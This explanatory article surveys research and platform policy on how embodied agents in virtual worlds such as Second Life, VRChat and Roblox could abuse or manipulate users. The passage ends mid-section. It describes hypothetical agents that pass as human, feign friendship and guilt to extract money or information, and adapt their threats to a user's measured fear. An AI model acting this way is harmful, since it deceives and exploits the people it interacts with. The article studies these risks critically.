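# How autonomous embodied agents in virtual worlds could abuse and manipulate their users

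## What an embodied agent is and what it would mean for one to abuse a user

An embodied agent is a software-controlled character with a visible body that interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or movement. Companies and researchers have built embodied agents to serve as sales assistants, tutors, personal trainers and companions. Some appear in virtual worlds, which are shared, persistent online spaces that people enter through an avatar, on a screen or in a headset. Most research on embodied agents is about making them useful and pleasant to deal with. Much less is about how they could abuse or manipulate the people they talk to, and on whose behalf they would do it.

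Suppose a company gives a software agent the task of getting money out of newcomers to a virtual world. The agent chooses the words and gestures of a man at the counter of a bar. When a newcomer who has never heard of the company steers her avatar into the bar, the man turns his head, waves her over and says he likes her coat. He asks where she is from and remembers the answer the next evening. On the fourth evening, he mentions that he is short of money.

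### Agents, avatars and virtual worlds

The woman's figure is an avatar and the man's is an agent. An avatar is the body through which a human user appears in a virtual world. The word comes from the Sanskrit for the descent of a Hindu god into the world, and *Avatars* (Bailenson and Blascovich, 2004) traces its digital use to online role-playing games of 1984. *Avatars and computer-mediated communication* (Nowak and Fox, 2018) found that some researchers call any digital figure an avatar, whoever or whatever controls it, while others use "agent" for figures controlled by a computer. It also points out that the distinction is never perfectly clean, since a program animates even a person's avatar when she presses a key. For abuse, what matters is who chooses what the figure says and does.

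An agent's body can be very simple. The glossary entry for *embodied (agents)* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* gives the early example of a 1991 program that appeared on screen as a cat icon.

*Toward a Definition* (Bell, 2008) describes a virtual world as a "synchronous, persistent network of people, represented as avatars", which networked computers make possible. Persistence means that an agent can meet the same person again and build on their last conversation. The definition also makes people essential, and a visitor who thinks of a virtual world this way will take a moving figure for a person. An agent can therefore pass as human without lying, because users take it for a person's avatar. Some researchers reviewed by Nowak and Fox have theorised that human-controlled figures influence people more than computer-controlled ones. If they are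 right, an operator gains influence over users by not disclosing that a computer controls the agent.

The operator is the person, company or state that deploys an agent and sets its goal. An agent is autonomous when it chooses its own actions from moment to moment with no person steering it, even if someone else chose its goal. De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, describes a wide range of capability, from scripted programs that use simple rules to turn a user's words back on her to systems that combine language with hand gestures, facial expressions and posture.

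### How the question arose

In an early warning, Heckman and Wobbrock (2000) argued in *Put Your Best Face Forward* that lifelike sales agents in web shops would endanger consumers, who might treat a limited program as a competent and trustworthy counterpart. They based their argument on American law and other people's experiments.

Five years later, researchers took up abuse under that name, but with people as the abusers. In the call for papers *Abuse*, Brahnam, De Angeli and Wallis (2005) invited contributions to a workshop in Rome on 12 September of that year. They observed that a hammer can ignore its user's anger, but a virtual assistant has to take part in "the games people play", some of which are abusive, so its designers need to decide how it should respond. In *ABUSE*, De Angeli (2005) estimated, from evidence she called anecdotal, that 20 to 30% of utterances to chatbots and embodied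 agents in public places were abusive. A second workshop was held in Montreal in April 2006. *Misuse and abuse of interactive technologies* (De Angeli, Brahnam and colleagues, 2006) described its subject as "human beings abusing computers", from verbal attacks on conversational agents to physical attacks on the hardware.

There were exceptions. For the Rome workshop, Dix, Gilleade and colleagues (2005) outlined projects in *Dark Lancaster* in which they deliberately set out to design "bad" situations. *Misuse And Abuse Of Interactive Technologies*, the call for papers for a planned special issue of the journal Interaction Studies, came closer still. It stated that a computer which serves as a medium for emotion "implies the possibility of harming the user", but nearly all the questions it listed were about users who abuse machines or one another.

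Chris Creed and Russell Beale, computer scientists at the University of Birmingham, considered the reverse case, in which agents abuse users, first in a paper for the Montreal workshop and then in an article for *Interaction Studies*. In the article, *Abusive interactions with embodied agents*, Creed and Beale (2008) observed that research had focused on how embodied agents could improve human–computer interaction, so their potential "to abuse and manipulate users for questionable purposes" was little understood. They pointed to opportunities for abuse in virtual worlds, discussed how people's social interactions with agents contribute to it, and proposed ways to reduce the risk. Few people seem to have built on the article. In March 2026 the publisher's page listed two publications citing it, though the index it uses may be incomplete.

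Creed and Beale were also building a persuasive agent themselves. *'Embodied Interfaces'*, their paper for another Montreal workshop that same spring, described a virtual nutrition coach that would use therapists' techniques to get people to eat better. Other researchers had found that users like and trust agents that show emotion more than agents that show none, and people take advice more readily from those they like and trust. Creed and Beale wanted to know whether this is also true of advice from software. They planned to give participants an emotional or an unemotional coach, let them read about healthy eating for as long as they wished, and then question them. A later version would run for about four weeks. The man in the bar relies on the same assumption that the coach was meant to test, but he has a different goal.

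### Abuse, manipulation and their neighbours

Abuse is conduct towards a user that would count as abusive if it came from a person, such as intrusion, insults, threats, humiliation or the exploitation of attachment. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it, without giving reasons. Either can occur without the other. For example, an agent could abuse a newcomer by shouting insults at her without manipulating her into anything. Flattering her into buying a hat she can easily afford would be manipulation but, on most views, not abuse.

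Manipulation is easier to recognize when compared with other ways of getting someone to do something. Suppose the agent in the bar has the goal of selling the woman a plot of virtual land.

- It shows her the plot, compares the price with that of the plots nearby and leaves her to decide. This is persuasion.
- It tells her that the plot is guaranteed to gain ten per cent a year, which is false. This is lying. Heckman and Wobbrock have nearly the same example, an agent scripted to promise a guaranteed 10% return on an investment that in fact depends on the stock market, and they count it as fraud.
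- It threatens to show her friends what she said about them unless she buys. This is coercion. Her judgement is in perfect order, and the threat works because she understands it.
- It spends four evenings becoming her friend, and when she hesitates its face falls. It has said nothing untrue about the land and threatened nothing. She buys because she feels guilty. This is manipulation.

In practice, agents mix these. Heckman and Wobbrock imagine an "Astrology Ally" that remembers a user's birthday, tastes and troubles until she grows attached to it, and then charges her for astrological investment advice. They also imagine an agent that looks like a golf professional and swings a club of a recognisable brand. Shoppers may conclude that the professional recommends the club, even though the agent says nothing.

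Manipulation is hardest to distinguish from persuasion, because honest salespeople also smile at customers, and legal definitions do not settle the question for everyday use. A rough test is whether the influence would still be effective if the user knew how it worked. If the woman knew that software had timed the fallen face to close a sale, the expression would probably influence her much less, but the comparison of prices would be as good as before. The test can fail because some tricks work even on people who know them well.

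### Whether software can abuse anyone

It may seem wrong to say that a program abuses people if it has no intentions. De Angeli recounts a similar dispute over whether a machine can be abused when it feels nothing, in which one side dismissed "robot abuse" as sentimentalism. That objection doesn't apply when a program mistreats a person, because the person suffers. The doubt here is about the program, which lacks a mind.

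One answer defines abuse by what the victim undergoes. A woman whom a stranger mocks in front of a crowd is humiliated, and her humiliation is not obviously smaller if she learns afterwards that nobody meant it. Mockery differs from a falling branch, which also hurts people but isn't called abuse, because mockery has a meaning and a target, and the woman understood both, whatever produced the words.

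The other answer holds that abuse is an act and needs an abuser, who must be the operator. Heckman and Wobbrock make the legal version of this argument. Sales staff and advisers fill what they call "culpable roles", jobs with duties towards a client, in which a negligent human can be liable. An agent in such a job cannot be liable, so responsibility passes to its designer, to whoever configured it for the task, or to both. This fits the man in the bar very well, but it fits less well when an agent adapts to each user, because then, as they concede, neither party may be able to foresee what it will say. They thought that courts might still hold both responsible. American law already allowed for misrepresentation without intent. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that someone should have known that the agent would mislead, and innocent misrepresentation does not depend on the designer's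 state of mind.

That makes somebody answerable, but it doesn't make them an abuser. A company whose agent treats users cruelly, though nobody chose that, has been careless rather than cruel. It is better to use the first answer, what the user underwent, to decide whether there was abuse, and the second, the operator's part in it, to decide who is to blame and for what. If we relied on the second answer alone, we couldn't call unplanned conduct abuse, however badly it hurt someone.

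### Why people respond to a character they know is software

In a 1996 book, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed the "media equation", the thesis that people respond socially to computers and other media, much as they do to other people, even though they know they are dealing with machines. Heckman and Wobbrock's warning draws on two of the book's findings: even crude stick figures elicit a social response, and media presented as specialists seem more competent and are better liked. An agent that looks like a racing driver should therefore sell more cars than one that looks like a cartoon animal, regardless of either agent's actual expertise.

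The equation has limits. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a "student" increasingly strong electric shocks, with a physical robot as the student. All the participants went up to the highest voltage, compared with the 40% the researchers cite from Milgram. People evidently have fewer scruples about hurting a robot than about hurting a person. But abuse by an agent depends on how machines can affect people, and someone who would shock a robot without qualms could still be hurt when it insults them.

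Presence is a user's tendency to respond to a virtual place or character as if it were real. In 2006, Mel Slater and colleagues ran another version of Milgram's experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman playing the student. The philosopher Peter Goldie discusses it in a chapter on people's feelings towards technology. All the participants knew for certain that neither the woman nor the shocks were real, but those who saw and heard her tended to react in their feelings, behaviour and bodies as if she were. Telling users that a character is software may therefore not be enough to stop them from responding to it as if it were real. The experiment is relevant to embodied agents because the character had a body and a voice, but the participants were distressed by hurting her, which doesn't show that she could have hurt them.

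### Three questions for every case

Of each case it is worth asking what form the conduct takes, what the body and the conversation contribute, and whose purpose it serves.

Threats, false friendship and well-timed smiles harm users in different ways, so a remedy for one may not work against another.

Early evidence that a body makes a difference was weak. Creed and Beale report that opponents of embodiment argue that if people treat even a plain computer as a social being, there is no need to give it a face. De Angeli cites a 2007 meta-analysis that found no support for the "persona effect", the claim that embodied agents bring out positive emotions and social connection and so make users more productive. Heckman and Wobbrock thought natural language was arguably the strongest of an agent's humanlike qualities. In a footnote they mention a man who tried to start a sexual relationship with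 Julia, a program that had no body and conversed entirely in text. Results obtained with text therefore cannot simply be credited to a body, and each finding must be identified as evidence about a body, a voice or text alone.

There are still reasons to expect that a body adds something. Movement makes even a cartoon lamp seem alive, and gestures convey information that people seldom notice receiving. De Angeli notes that users also react to a virtual body according to its apparent gender, ethnicity and attractiveness. An operator can choose the agent's face, which a human swindler cannot do. Conversation lets an agent observe a user's reaction and adjust its next move to get closer to its goal. In 2006 Creed and Beale called natural conversation a major technical obstacle for embodied agents. Language models, the AI systems trained on text that now generate most agents' conversation, have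 removed much of that obstacle.

The purpose may be money, information, political influence, cruelty or research. An adaptive agent may also develop conduct that neither its designer nor its operator chose, in which case the purpose is nobody's. The nutrition coach shows why purpose needs to be considered separately. An agent selling diet pills for a company could use much the same techniques, and someone who watched only the conversation might not be able to tell the two apart.

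## A bot that approached strangers in Second Life

Second Life is a virtual world that the American company Linden Lab opened in 2003. People use it on a screen and talk by text or voice. Some avatars are controlled by agents, which users call bots. Bots log in through ordinary accounts and look like anyone else's avatar. *Spatial Social Behavior in Second Life* (Friedman, Steed and Slater, 2007) reported an experiment in which a bot walked up to strangers, greeted them and then moved closer. The bot typed its greeting and had no other conversation.

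### How the bot worked

In Second Life, avatars can wear objects that contain small programs called scripts. The researchers put their script in a ring, so other users saw an avatar wearing a ring. Scripts can detect nearby avatars, read their names and positions, and post lines in the text chat, so the avatar could find people and greet them without anyone controlling it.

The routine went like this:

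1. Search for an avatar standing alone.
2. Walk towards it and stop 4 metres away.
3. Greet it by name and wait 2 seconds.
4. Move in to 1.2 metres.
5. Watch for 10 seconds and record whether the avatar moves.

The bot followed a fixed routine. It observed people's reactions but did not use them to choose its next move.

In 1966 the anthropologist Edward T. Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. Roughly, the intimate zone extends to 45 centimetres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres, and everything beyond that is public. At 4 metres the bot stood just inside the public zone, where a stranger's presence means very little. At 1.2 metres it stood on the border between the social zone, where people deal with shop assistants, and the personal zone, which they mostly keep for friends. These borders are approximate, because Hall worked largely from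 observations of middle-class Americans and thought that the distances varied between cultures.

It isn't obvious that any of this should apply to avatars, because the users' real bodies aren't near each other and a Second Life user normally sees her own avatar from a few metres behind it. Yee, Bailenson and colleagues, in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being Digital*, had gathered data from Second Life avatars to see whether the social norms of the physical world carry over, and their subtitle refers to the "persistence" of those norms. Friedman and colleagues had similar data, including 49 pairs of interacting avatars, and found signs that users position their avatars differently when interacting with someone. But observing pairs can't show what would happen if one avatar suddenly came closer to the other. Testing that requires someone to approach, and a bot can do so in the same way every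 time.

### What people did

The bot approached 28 avatars. Twenty answered the greeting and 12 moved away or shifted position during the 10 seconds, so at least four did both.

Avatars also move for reasons unrelated to a bot, so the 12 that moved have to be compared with a baseline. The researchers' data contained 65 changes of position in 172 minutes, or about one every 159 seconds. The bot watched 28 avatars for 10 seconds each, 280 seconds in all, so about 1.8 moves would be expected at that rate.

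A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. If avatars moved independently at the baseline rate, 12 or more changes in 280 seconds would occur less than once in a million attempts. People's movements do come in bursts, which makes the real odds less extreme, but the bursts would have to be very pronounced to explain the gap on their own.

It is much less clear what people were reacting to. The experiment had no control condition, such as a bot that gave the same greeting but stayed at 4 metres, or one that came up to 1.2 metres in silence. A woman who turns her avatar out of politeness towards someone who has just said her name has also shifted position. The numbers therefore support the claim that a greeting followed by an approach gets people to move their avatars, but they are weaker evidence that people felt crowded.

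The researchers also didn't know who sat behind each avatar. Some of the eight that never answered may have belonged to people who had left their keyboards, and one or two may have been bots. If so, the share of attentive people who reacted was higher than 12 in 28. The sample was also small, and people who stand alone in a virtual world may be unusual. They could be new, or they could want to be left in peace.

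The 20 replies are at least as relevant to abuse as the 12 movements, because an agent with almost no abilities got an answer from 71% of the strangers it spoke to. The experiment did not include a bodiless greeting, such as a private message from an unknown account, so we don't know how much the agent's body contributed to that rate.

### Intrusion, observation and silence

The bot intruded on people. It did a mild version of what a man would be doing if he looked for people sitting alone in a park, called each by name, stepped up to within arm's reach and stared for ten seconds. Most people would find him unpleasant, and some would be frightened. The bot also recorded people's reactions without their knowledge, and it passed as human by not saying what it was.

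In *Getting acquainted in Second Life*, Pallay, Rehm and Kurdyukova (2009) started from the problem that a user cannot be sure whether the figure in front of her is someone's avatar or an autonomous character posing as an inhabitant. They asked whether such a character could establish trust, focusing on the first meeting.

The 2007 bot was a research tool, and its routine did not include asking for consent or explaining what it was. Researchers who only watch people in public places often don't ask for consent, but this bot provoked the behaviour it recorded. A reasonable defence is that a warning would have spoiled the measurement and the intrusion lasted seconds. That defence weakens as approaches become longer and more numerous, and software makes it easy to approach more people.

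The routine would need almost no change to serve other purposes. Picking lone avatars makes sense in an experiment because a companion would muddle the result. A swindler would also pick lone avatars, and he would see the 20 who replied as people worth visiting again.

Designers have since built defences against unwelcome closeness. McIntosh's main example in *What do policymakers need to know about harassment in the metaverse?* is the "personal space bubble", now available in most social apps for virtual-reality headsets. A bubble keeps other avatars at a set distance or makes them invisible and inaudible when they come too close. Designers at Google and Meta have used Hall's zones to think about such spaces, though McIntosh notes that Google's version leaves out his point about culture. A large enough bubble would have prevented the bot's last step. McIntosh objects that bubbles put the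 work on the victim, who has to set up the protection beforehand or fumble for it during the harassment, while the harasser meets no such obstacle. She was writing about harassment by people, and about headsets, where presence may make an intrusion feel worse than it does on a screen. Her objection seems stronger for bots, because a person whom everyone blocks may get bored and leave, but a bot can keep trying other avatars.

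### When the bot can hold a conversation

A malicious bot that could talk could use much more than distance to manipulate people. People in virtual worlds, like passengers on long train journeys, often become close very quickly and tell strangers intimate things, partly because they don't expect to meet again. Confiding in a stranger is safe as long as they're right. But a bot can store every word, come back the following evening and share what it heard with other bots or with its operator.

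A bot that looks like a person's avatar could strike up an acquaintance with a user, build a relationship and wait until the user trusts it. It could then use that trust to get money or confidential information, or to do emotional harm. Some users hope that a friendship in the virtual world will continue outside it, and the bot can take its time with them. A person could also take over the avatar for the difficult conversations and hand it back to the bot afterwards, or several bots could target one user together.

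This kind of deception doesn't require breaking into anything. In 2006 the security researcher Annarita Giani described attacks on a "cognitive channel", meaning the communication between people and the technology they use. These attacks exploit the difference between what people believe about a system and how it works. In a virtual world, it can be enough for a user to mistakenly believe that a person controls the friendly avatar at the next table.

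This scenario is hypothetical but believable, and its two parts, bots and fraud, have been seen separately in Second Life. Bots were common there by 2010 and hard to identify. Fraud is also common. According to modemworld.me's *June 2026 SL Trust and Safety User Group meeting* (2026), phishing, in which fraudsters send links to fake pages that collect passwords, had been a growing problem for several years. Those links arrive as text in group chats and private messages, and nothing in the meeting's notes connects them to bots that befriend users.

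### What Second Life requires of bots

Linden Lab permits bots. Its *Scripted Agent Policy* covers any program that automates access to Second Life through the interfaces meant for the viewing software. Anyone whose account runs mainly as a bot must declare this to the company on a status page. When the setting was new, Nino (2009), in *Second Life users can flag accounts as bots, to no effect*, compared it to asking law-abiding gun owners to leave their names at the police station. The policy has since grown and now forbids bots to inflate a place's visitor numbers, buy up cheap land on the company's own continents, bypass users' privacy settings or send more than 5,000 messages a day in total across one owner's bots. Anyone who takes residents' personal data out of Second Life remains subject to privacy law.

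Linden Lab's bot policy would require the owners of the bot with the ring to register it and handle the data lawfully. A few dozen greetings would be far below the message limit. The owners would not have to make the bot tell the people it greeted that it was a program, because the policy mostly covers load, fairness and data and has no rule against pretending to be a person in conversation. Linden Lab's separate rules on harassment might apply to a crueller bot.

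At a meeting in July 2026, residents complained that they couldn't easily tell a registered bot from an unregistered one and asked for a line in the profile to show the difference. Linden Lab was still only tracking that request, according to modemworld.me's *July 2026 SL Trust and Safety User Group meeting* (2026). In *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*, a resident called Bumping Pixels has proposed going further, with a visible label, a stated purpose and a link to the person responsible for the bot. Another resident replied that anything a user could mistake for a human should carry a clear label. Bumping Pixels pointed out that most bots only do chores such as sending group invitations, and that only a tiny share hold conversations.

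Since 28 March 2023, Linden Lab has let landowners bar bots from their regions. The setting blocks only registered bots, according to modemworld.me's *Scripted Agent Access control for Second Life regions* (2023). Residents can file abuse reports about unregistered bots. Linden Lab receives 350 to 400 abuse reports of all kinds a day and has people rather than AI tools investigate them, and by July 2026 it had a backlog.

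The switch was a response to bots that watched people. Residents had objected to BonnieBots, a system whose bots travelled around Second Life collecting data, including data about users, for use elsewhere. By June 2026 Linden Lab had banned BonnieBots completely, which worried the owners of harmless survey bots. They asked what was still allowed. A member of the safety team offered to look for something the company could publish.

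### Second Life's language-model characters

RealClearBooks' *There Will Never Be Another Second Life* (2023) describes one of the first bots in Second Life to run on a language model, a humanoid rabbit in a novelty shop. The shop's owner installed it as a clerk, but it kept trying to sell things that were not for sale, so he made it a greeter.

In March 2024 Linden Lab announced a partnership with Convai, a company that makes AI characters. Convai's founder said in Wccftech's *Convai Shows Off Unity AI NPC Demo, Announces New Features and Partnerships* that the aim was to drive "engagement and utility" among users. The partnership produced the Character Designer, which let paying members make talking characters. According to modemworld.me's *LL announce a pause in the current SL AI character designer project* (2025), Linden Lab launched the tool in December 2024, suspended it soon afterwards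 because of residents' reactions, reopened it at the end of February 2025 and switched it off from 1 September. The company called this a pause, but it did not keep the characters or their memories. Some early objections concerned privacy, and SL Newser (2025) reported that residents feared their private chats would be exposed.

The characters were very different from the bot with the ring. Linden Lab's *Getting Started with the AI Character Designer* explains that each one used a separate free account. Its owner wrote its backstory and manner of speaking, and decided whether it could start conversations. On request, the character could follow someone, blow a kiss, cry or throw a tantrum. Linden Lab offered "personal companion" as the available purpose and promised public characters, such as shop greeters, for later. Switching a character on automatically marked its account as a scripted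 agent, so owners could not forget to register it.

Linden Lab may not have kept to that standard itself. The evidence is one resident's undated complaint, posted under Second Life's *Scripted Agents*, about Castaway Cove, an official island with AI characters on it. Some of the characters were obviously bots, but others had names like a real resident's and no scripted-agent mark. The resident identified these by checking when the accounts were created and by sending them messages, which the resident says normal users will not do. Another visitor was unsure about the resident too, and asked, "Are you some kind of bot?"

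### Labels in VRChat and Roblox

VRChat, a virtual world popular with headset users, has a labelling system with a different purpose, which is to let users filter out sensitive content they don't want to see. VRChat's *Creator Guidelines* require creators to put content warnings on worlds and avatars where needed, but this requirement doesn't settle whether someone who runs an avatar with software has to declare it.

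Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another and many players are children, has the clearest rule of the three. Under its *Games with Generative AI* guidelines, a game with AI conversation must notify users that they are talking to AI, at the start and throughout the session. This is a company rule, separate from any statutory duty to disclose. Roblox also closes a game to under-18s if its main purpose is open-ended conversation with an AI character, or if the character remembers users between sessions. On Roblox, the man in the bar would need a notice from his first word, and under-18s could not play a game that included him, because he remembers the newcomer's answer the next evening. The guidelines are for people who build AI characters into their games, and do not address someone who logs in as an ordinary player and uses software to talk for them.

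## Virtual characters that insult, shame and threaten

A label like the one Roblox requires tells a user that she is talking to software, but may not stop the software from hurting her. Researchers have built virtual characters that shout at people, belittle them and threaten to hit them, and have measured how people react. The participants knew the character was software, so these experiments also show roughly what a label can achieve on its own. Most of the characters had a body and a voice. They spoke from scripts and could not understand what people said to them.

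### A storyteller who loses her temper

In *Are Aggressive Agents as Scary as Aggressive Humans?* (2015), Blankendaal, Bosse and colleagues compared an angry agent with an angry person. They told 28 computer science students that the study was about attention and memory, and asked them to listen to a story about the history of the personal computer. Half heard it from an actress across the table. The other half heard it through headphones from a virtual woman on a monitor, who had the same actress's recorded voice and facial movements.

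After about six minutes the storyteller suddenly shouted at the student for not paying attention. Sensors recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat and is a common measure of arousal. These were the averages for the minute before the outburst and the minute after it:

| | Actress | Virtual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate before (beats per minute) | 89.7 | 77.3 |
| Heart rate after | 94.8 | 78.2 |
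| Skin conductance before (microsiemens) | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| Skin conductance after | 13.4 | 9.0 |

The rise in skin conductance among the agent's listeners is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the small change in their heart rate could easily be (p = 0.37). The actress raised skin conductance about three times as much as the agent did, though the students facing her were already more aroused before she shouted. The different starting points don't explain the whole gap, because skin conductance rose by 31% from its starting level with the actress and by 13% with the agent.

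It is less clear that the reproach caused any of this. A sudden loud noise also raises skin conductance, and the experiment had no group that heard the noise without the reproach, a problem that Blankendaal and colleagues acknowledge. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said the outburst had scared them, but groups of 14 are too small to show that an agent is as frightening as a person. Students may also have judged the agent's outburst by the standard of virtual characters rather than people.

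Students who felt more personally addressed by the storyteller generally reported more fear. The agent's complaint could have applied to any bored listener. An agent that, like the man in the bar, had spent four evenings talking to a newcomer could insult her far more personally.

### A stranger who threatens to strike

A virtual character normally can't physically harm users, and knowing this may protect them, much as it protects people watching a horror film. In *Virtually Bad* (2018), Bosse, Hartmann and colleagues tried to weaken that protection by making people believe a character could hurt them.

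The 52 participants, mostly students, wore a headset and sat in a virtual pub, looking for a friend they were supposed to meet. As soon as a participant looked at a man standing at the bar, he came over and asked angrily, "Hey, what are you looking at?" He had six lines, each more aggressive than the last. The software waited for the participant to finish answering and then played the next line, whatever the answer. Halfway through, the man leaned over the table, and at the end he moved his arm as if to hit the participant.

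Everyone wore electrodes on two fingers, which measured skin conductance and never delivered a shock. The researchers told 26 people what the electrodes were really for. They told the other 26 that the man could use them to give a mild shock, comparable to touching an electric cattle fence, and showed them a staged video of someone receiving one.

Skin conductance rose in both groups, but more in the group that expected a shock. The threat of a shock accounted for about 9% of the variation in the change (partial eta squared = 0.09). Reported anxiety and stress also rose in both groups, but the threat made no significant difference to either. The rise in reported anxiety was very large (partial eta squared = 0.93). No group met a friendly stranger for comparison, so some of that rise may have come from wearing a headset and talking aloud to a character while an experimenter sat nearby.

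Bosse and colleagues suggest two ordinary explanations for why participants' ratings didn't match their bodies' reactions. Each participant met only one version of the man, and so had nothing to compare him with when choosing a number on a scale. They also answered after the encounter, when they may have partly forgotten how they had felt. Another possibility is that their bodies registered a danger that they didn't notice or wouldn't admit to.

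Another explanation is that skin conductance measures arousal rather than fear, and expecting a shock raises arousal no matter who will give it. Every group that expected a shock also faced a hostile man, so the extra arousal may have had little to do with him.

The extra arousal could also be due to chance. The groups differed on only one of four measures, skin conductance, with a p-value of about 0.03. A common correction for four comparisons would require a value below 0.0125. The similar self-reports don't prove much either, because groups of 26 would reliably reveal only a large difference.

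Both groups said they had become more anxious, so the split doesn't mean that the participants were fine. If abuse depends on what the user experienced, her account of it should normally count for more than how much she sweated. The two measures also seem to track different things. Participants who found the man more lifelike, or felt more strongly that he was aware of them, tended to report more anxiety (correlations of 0.44 and 0.45), but neither impression was noticeably related to skin conductance. These correlations can't show whether finding a character lifelike makes people more anxious or the anxiety makes him seem more lifelike.

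An operator can automatically measure a user's skin conductance during the conversation. Bosse and colleagues were already developing an agent that adjusts its aggression to this measurement. A trainer could use such a feedback loop to keep stress at a level the trainee can handle, but an abuser could use it to find out what frightens a particular user most.

They also proposed studying agents that threaten to disclose sensitive information about a user, or that decide how much money a player wins. An operator could carry out both threats without attaching a device to the user's finger.

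### Blows to a virtual body

Other researchers have used devices that people can feel. Bosse and colleagues describe a vibrating vest that was apparently too weak to make a hostile agent convincing. They also describe an experiment in which 16 people wore a light exoskeleton, a mechanical frame that applies forces to the body, while a virtual figure touched and punched their avatars. When people could feel the contact, they reported stronger reactions and their skin conductance rose. The figure didn't speak, so the experiment can't show what touch would add to a verbal threat.

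A virtual blow can affect users even if they don't physically feel it. Slater, Spanlang and colleagues (2010), in *First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality*, gave male volunteers the body of a virtual girl. According to Live Science's *OUCH! Virtual Girl Slaps Real Guys*, the girl's virtual mother then slapped her three times, and the men's hearts slowed and sped up again within five seconds, a typical response to a disturbing event. Men who had seen the girl from the outside didn't react the same way. The review *Immersive Virtual Reality and Virtual Embodiment for Pain Relief* describes a similar result. When a virtual knife stabbed the participants' virtual body, activity in their motor cortex showed that they were preparing to pull their hand away.

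A slap should therefore have a weaker physical effect in Second Life, where users normally see their avatar from behind, than in a headset world where they see through its eyes.

### Humiliation in a job interview

Psychologists usually regard shame as an emotion that needs another person, and some think it arises only if we care about that person's opinion. *Can Social Agents elicit Shame as Humans do?* (Schneeberger, Scholtes and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a virtual agent could also elicit shame. In practice job interviews with 103 students, about half met a human interviewer and the rest met Susanne, a life-size agent on a screen.

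In half of the interviews of each kind, the interviewer made five humiliating remarks. She said that the student's outfit didn't really fit them, that their account of themselves didn't stand out, and that other applicants had given better answers. She said she could see no sign of a skill the student had listed as a strength in a questionnaire two days earlier. Finally, she told them they would probably never find a company they would fit into.

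People often hide shame or don't recognise it, so the researchers looked for it in video recordings. After each of the five remarks, they checked for five signs, for a maximum of 25: looking away, turning the head away, touching the head, shrinking and falling silent. Students showed 7.66 signs on average in the humiliating interviews and 5.87 in the neutral ones, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (partial eta squared 0.13). They also reported more unease in the humiliating interviews, 4.45 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The signs aren't specific to shame, as the high count in the neutral interviews shows, because people also look away and go quiet when they are thinking.

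Among the students who heard the humiliating remarks, those with the human interviewer showed 7.28 signs on average and those with Susanne 8.04. Schneeberger and colleagues concluded that agents can cause as much shame as people, but their evidence for equality is weak. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by only about three to one for the number of signs and about two to one for how unpleasant students found the remarks. Still, nothing suggests that the remarks hurt less when they came from an agent, since the averages on both measures were slightly worse with Susanne.

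### Embarrassing orders

An agent could also get a user to humiliate herself. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019), 60 women took what they believed was a creativity test. Over a video link, a virtual or human woman gave each of them up to 18 tasks, most of them more embarrassing than the last. The first task was to write down rhymes. Later tasks included singing, imitating a monkey and throwing a coffee cup on the floor, and the final one was to secretly pocket a pen on the way out. If a woman refused a task, the instructor asked again, and if she refused again, the session ended.

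On average the women completed 14.27 tasks for the agent and 14.43 for the human, and 45% of them completed all 18. Afterwards they reported more stress and considerably more shame, which rose from 1.52 to 2.44 on a five-point scale. None of these results differed significantly between the agent and the human. The Bayes factor favoured equal obedience by about five to one, somewhat stronger evidence than in the interview study.

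The agent in this experiment was not autonomous, because an experimenter secretly watched each woman through a webcam and controlled what it did. It is also unclear whether the women were obeying the agent. They had agreed to take part in a university experiment, most of them for course credit, and may have followed any instructor the university gave them. Without a group that received written instructions, we can't tell how much the agent's body and voice affected their obedience.

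Other experiments suggest that the character matters in some situations and the voice in others. Vice's *a robot made me do it* describes an experiment in which 86% of people kept working for a man in a lab coat but only 46% for a knee-high robot with a high-pitched voice. Schreuter found that quiz players followed advice from an assistant without a body significantly more often when it had a human voice than when it wrote text. Schneeberger (2023), in *Affective Reactions towards Socially Interactive Agents and their Computational Modeling*, concludes that people react to such agents very much as they do to humans. This fits her own experiments well, but the lower obedience to the robot shows that it doesn't hold for every artificial instructor.

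### What changes when people see the victim

In the virtual version of Milgram's experiment described earlier, people gave a virtual woman "shocks" for wrong answers. The study, *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), also compared a character with a body and voice to one that communicated in text. The 34 participants sat one at a time in a room with images projected on its walls. Twenty-three saw and heard the woman throughout, while the other 11 met her for a few seconds and then received her answers as text.

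All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks, but six of the 23 who saw the woman stopped early. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. Near the end the woman stopped answering, which the rules counted as a wrong answer. Those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "incorrect", while the text group waited seven. Eight people read the question to her again, though they knew nobody could hear it. Heart rates rose at the start in both groups, but only the group that saw her showed a significant rise by the end.

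These results can't all be attributed to the woman's visible body, because she also protested and demanded to stop, while the woman in the text condition never complained. Slater and colleagues say they don't know what effect written protests, or a voice alone, would have had. In a small pilot, three people saw a woman who neither protested nor showed pain. One of them still thought she looked uncomfortable and felt uneasy about continuing. This is only one person, but it suggests that some people will think a virtual character is suffering even when it shows no sign of it.

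The number who withdrew also has limitations as a measure. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop said they knew Milgram's study well, although this familiarity had no significant effect in the analysis. The researchers also excluded from the published figures one person who had stopped after only five shocks and another who had planned to leave early.

A manipulative agent can exploit a user's reluctance to hurt a character, which is different from the user being hurt by one. The agent whose face falls when a newcomer hesitates to buy land relies on this reluctance. Slater's participants were reluctant to hurt a virtual woman even though she was obviously not a real person.

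### Knowing that it isn't real, and leaving

An obvious objection to worrying about any of this is that the user knows the character isn't real and can leave whenever she likes.

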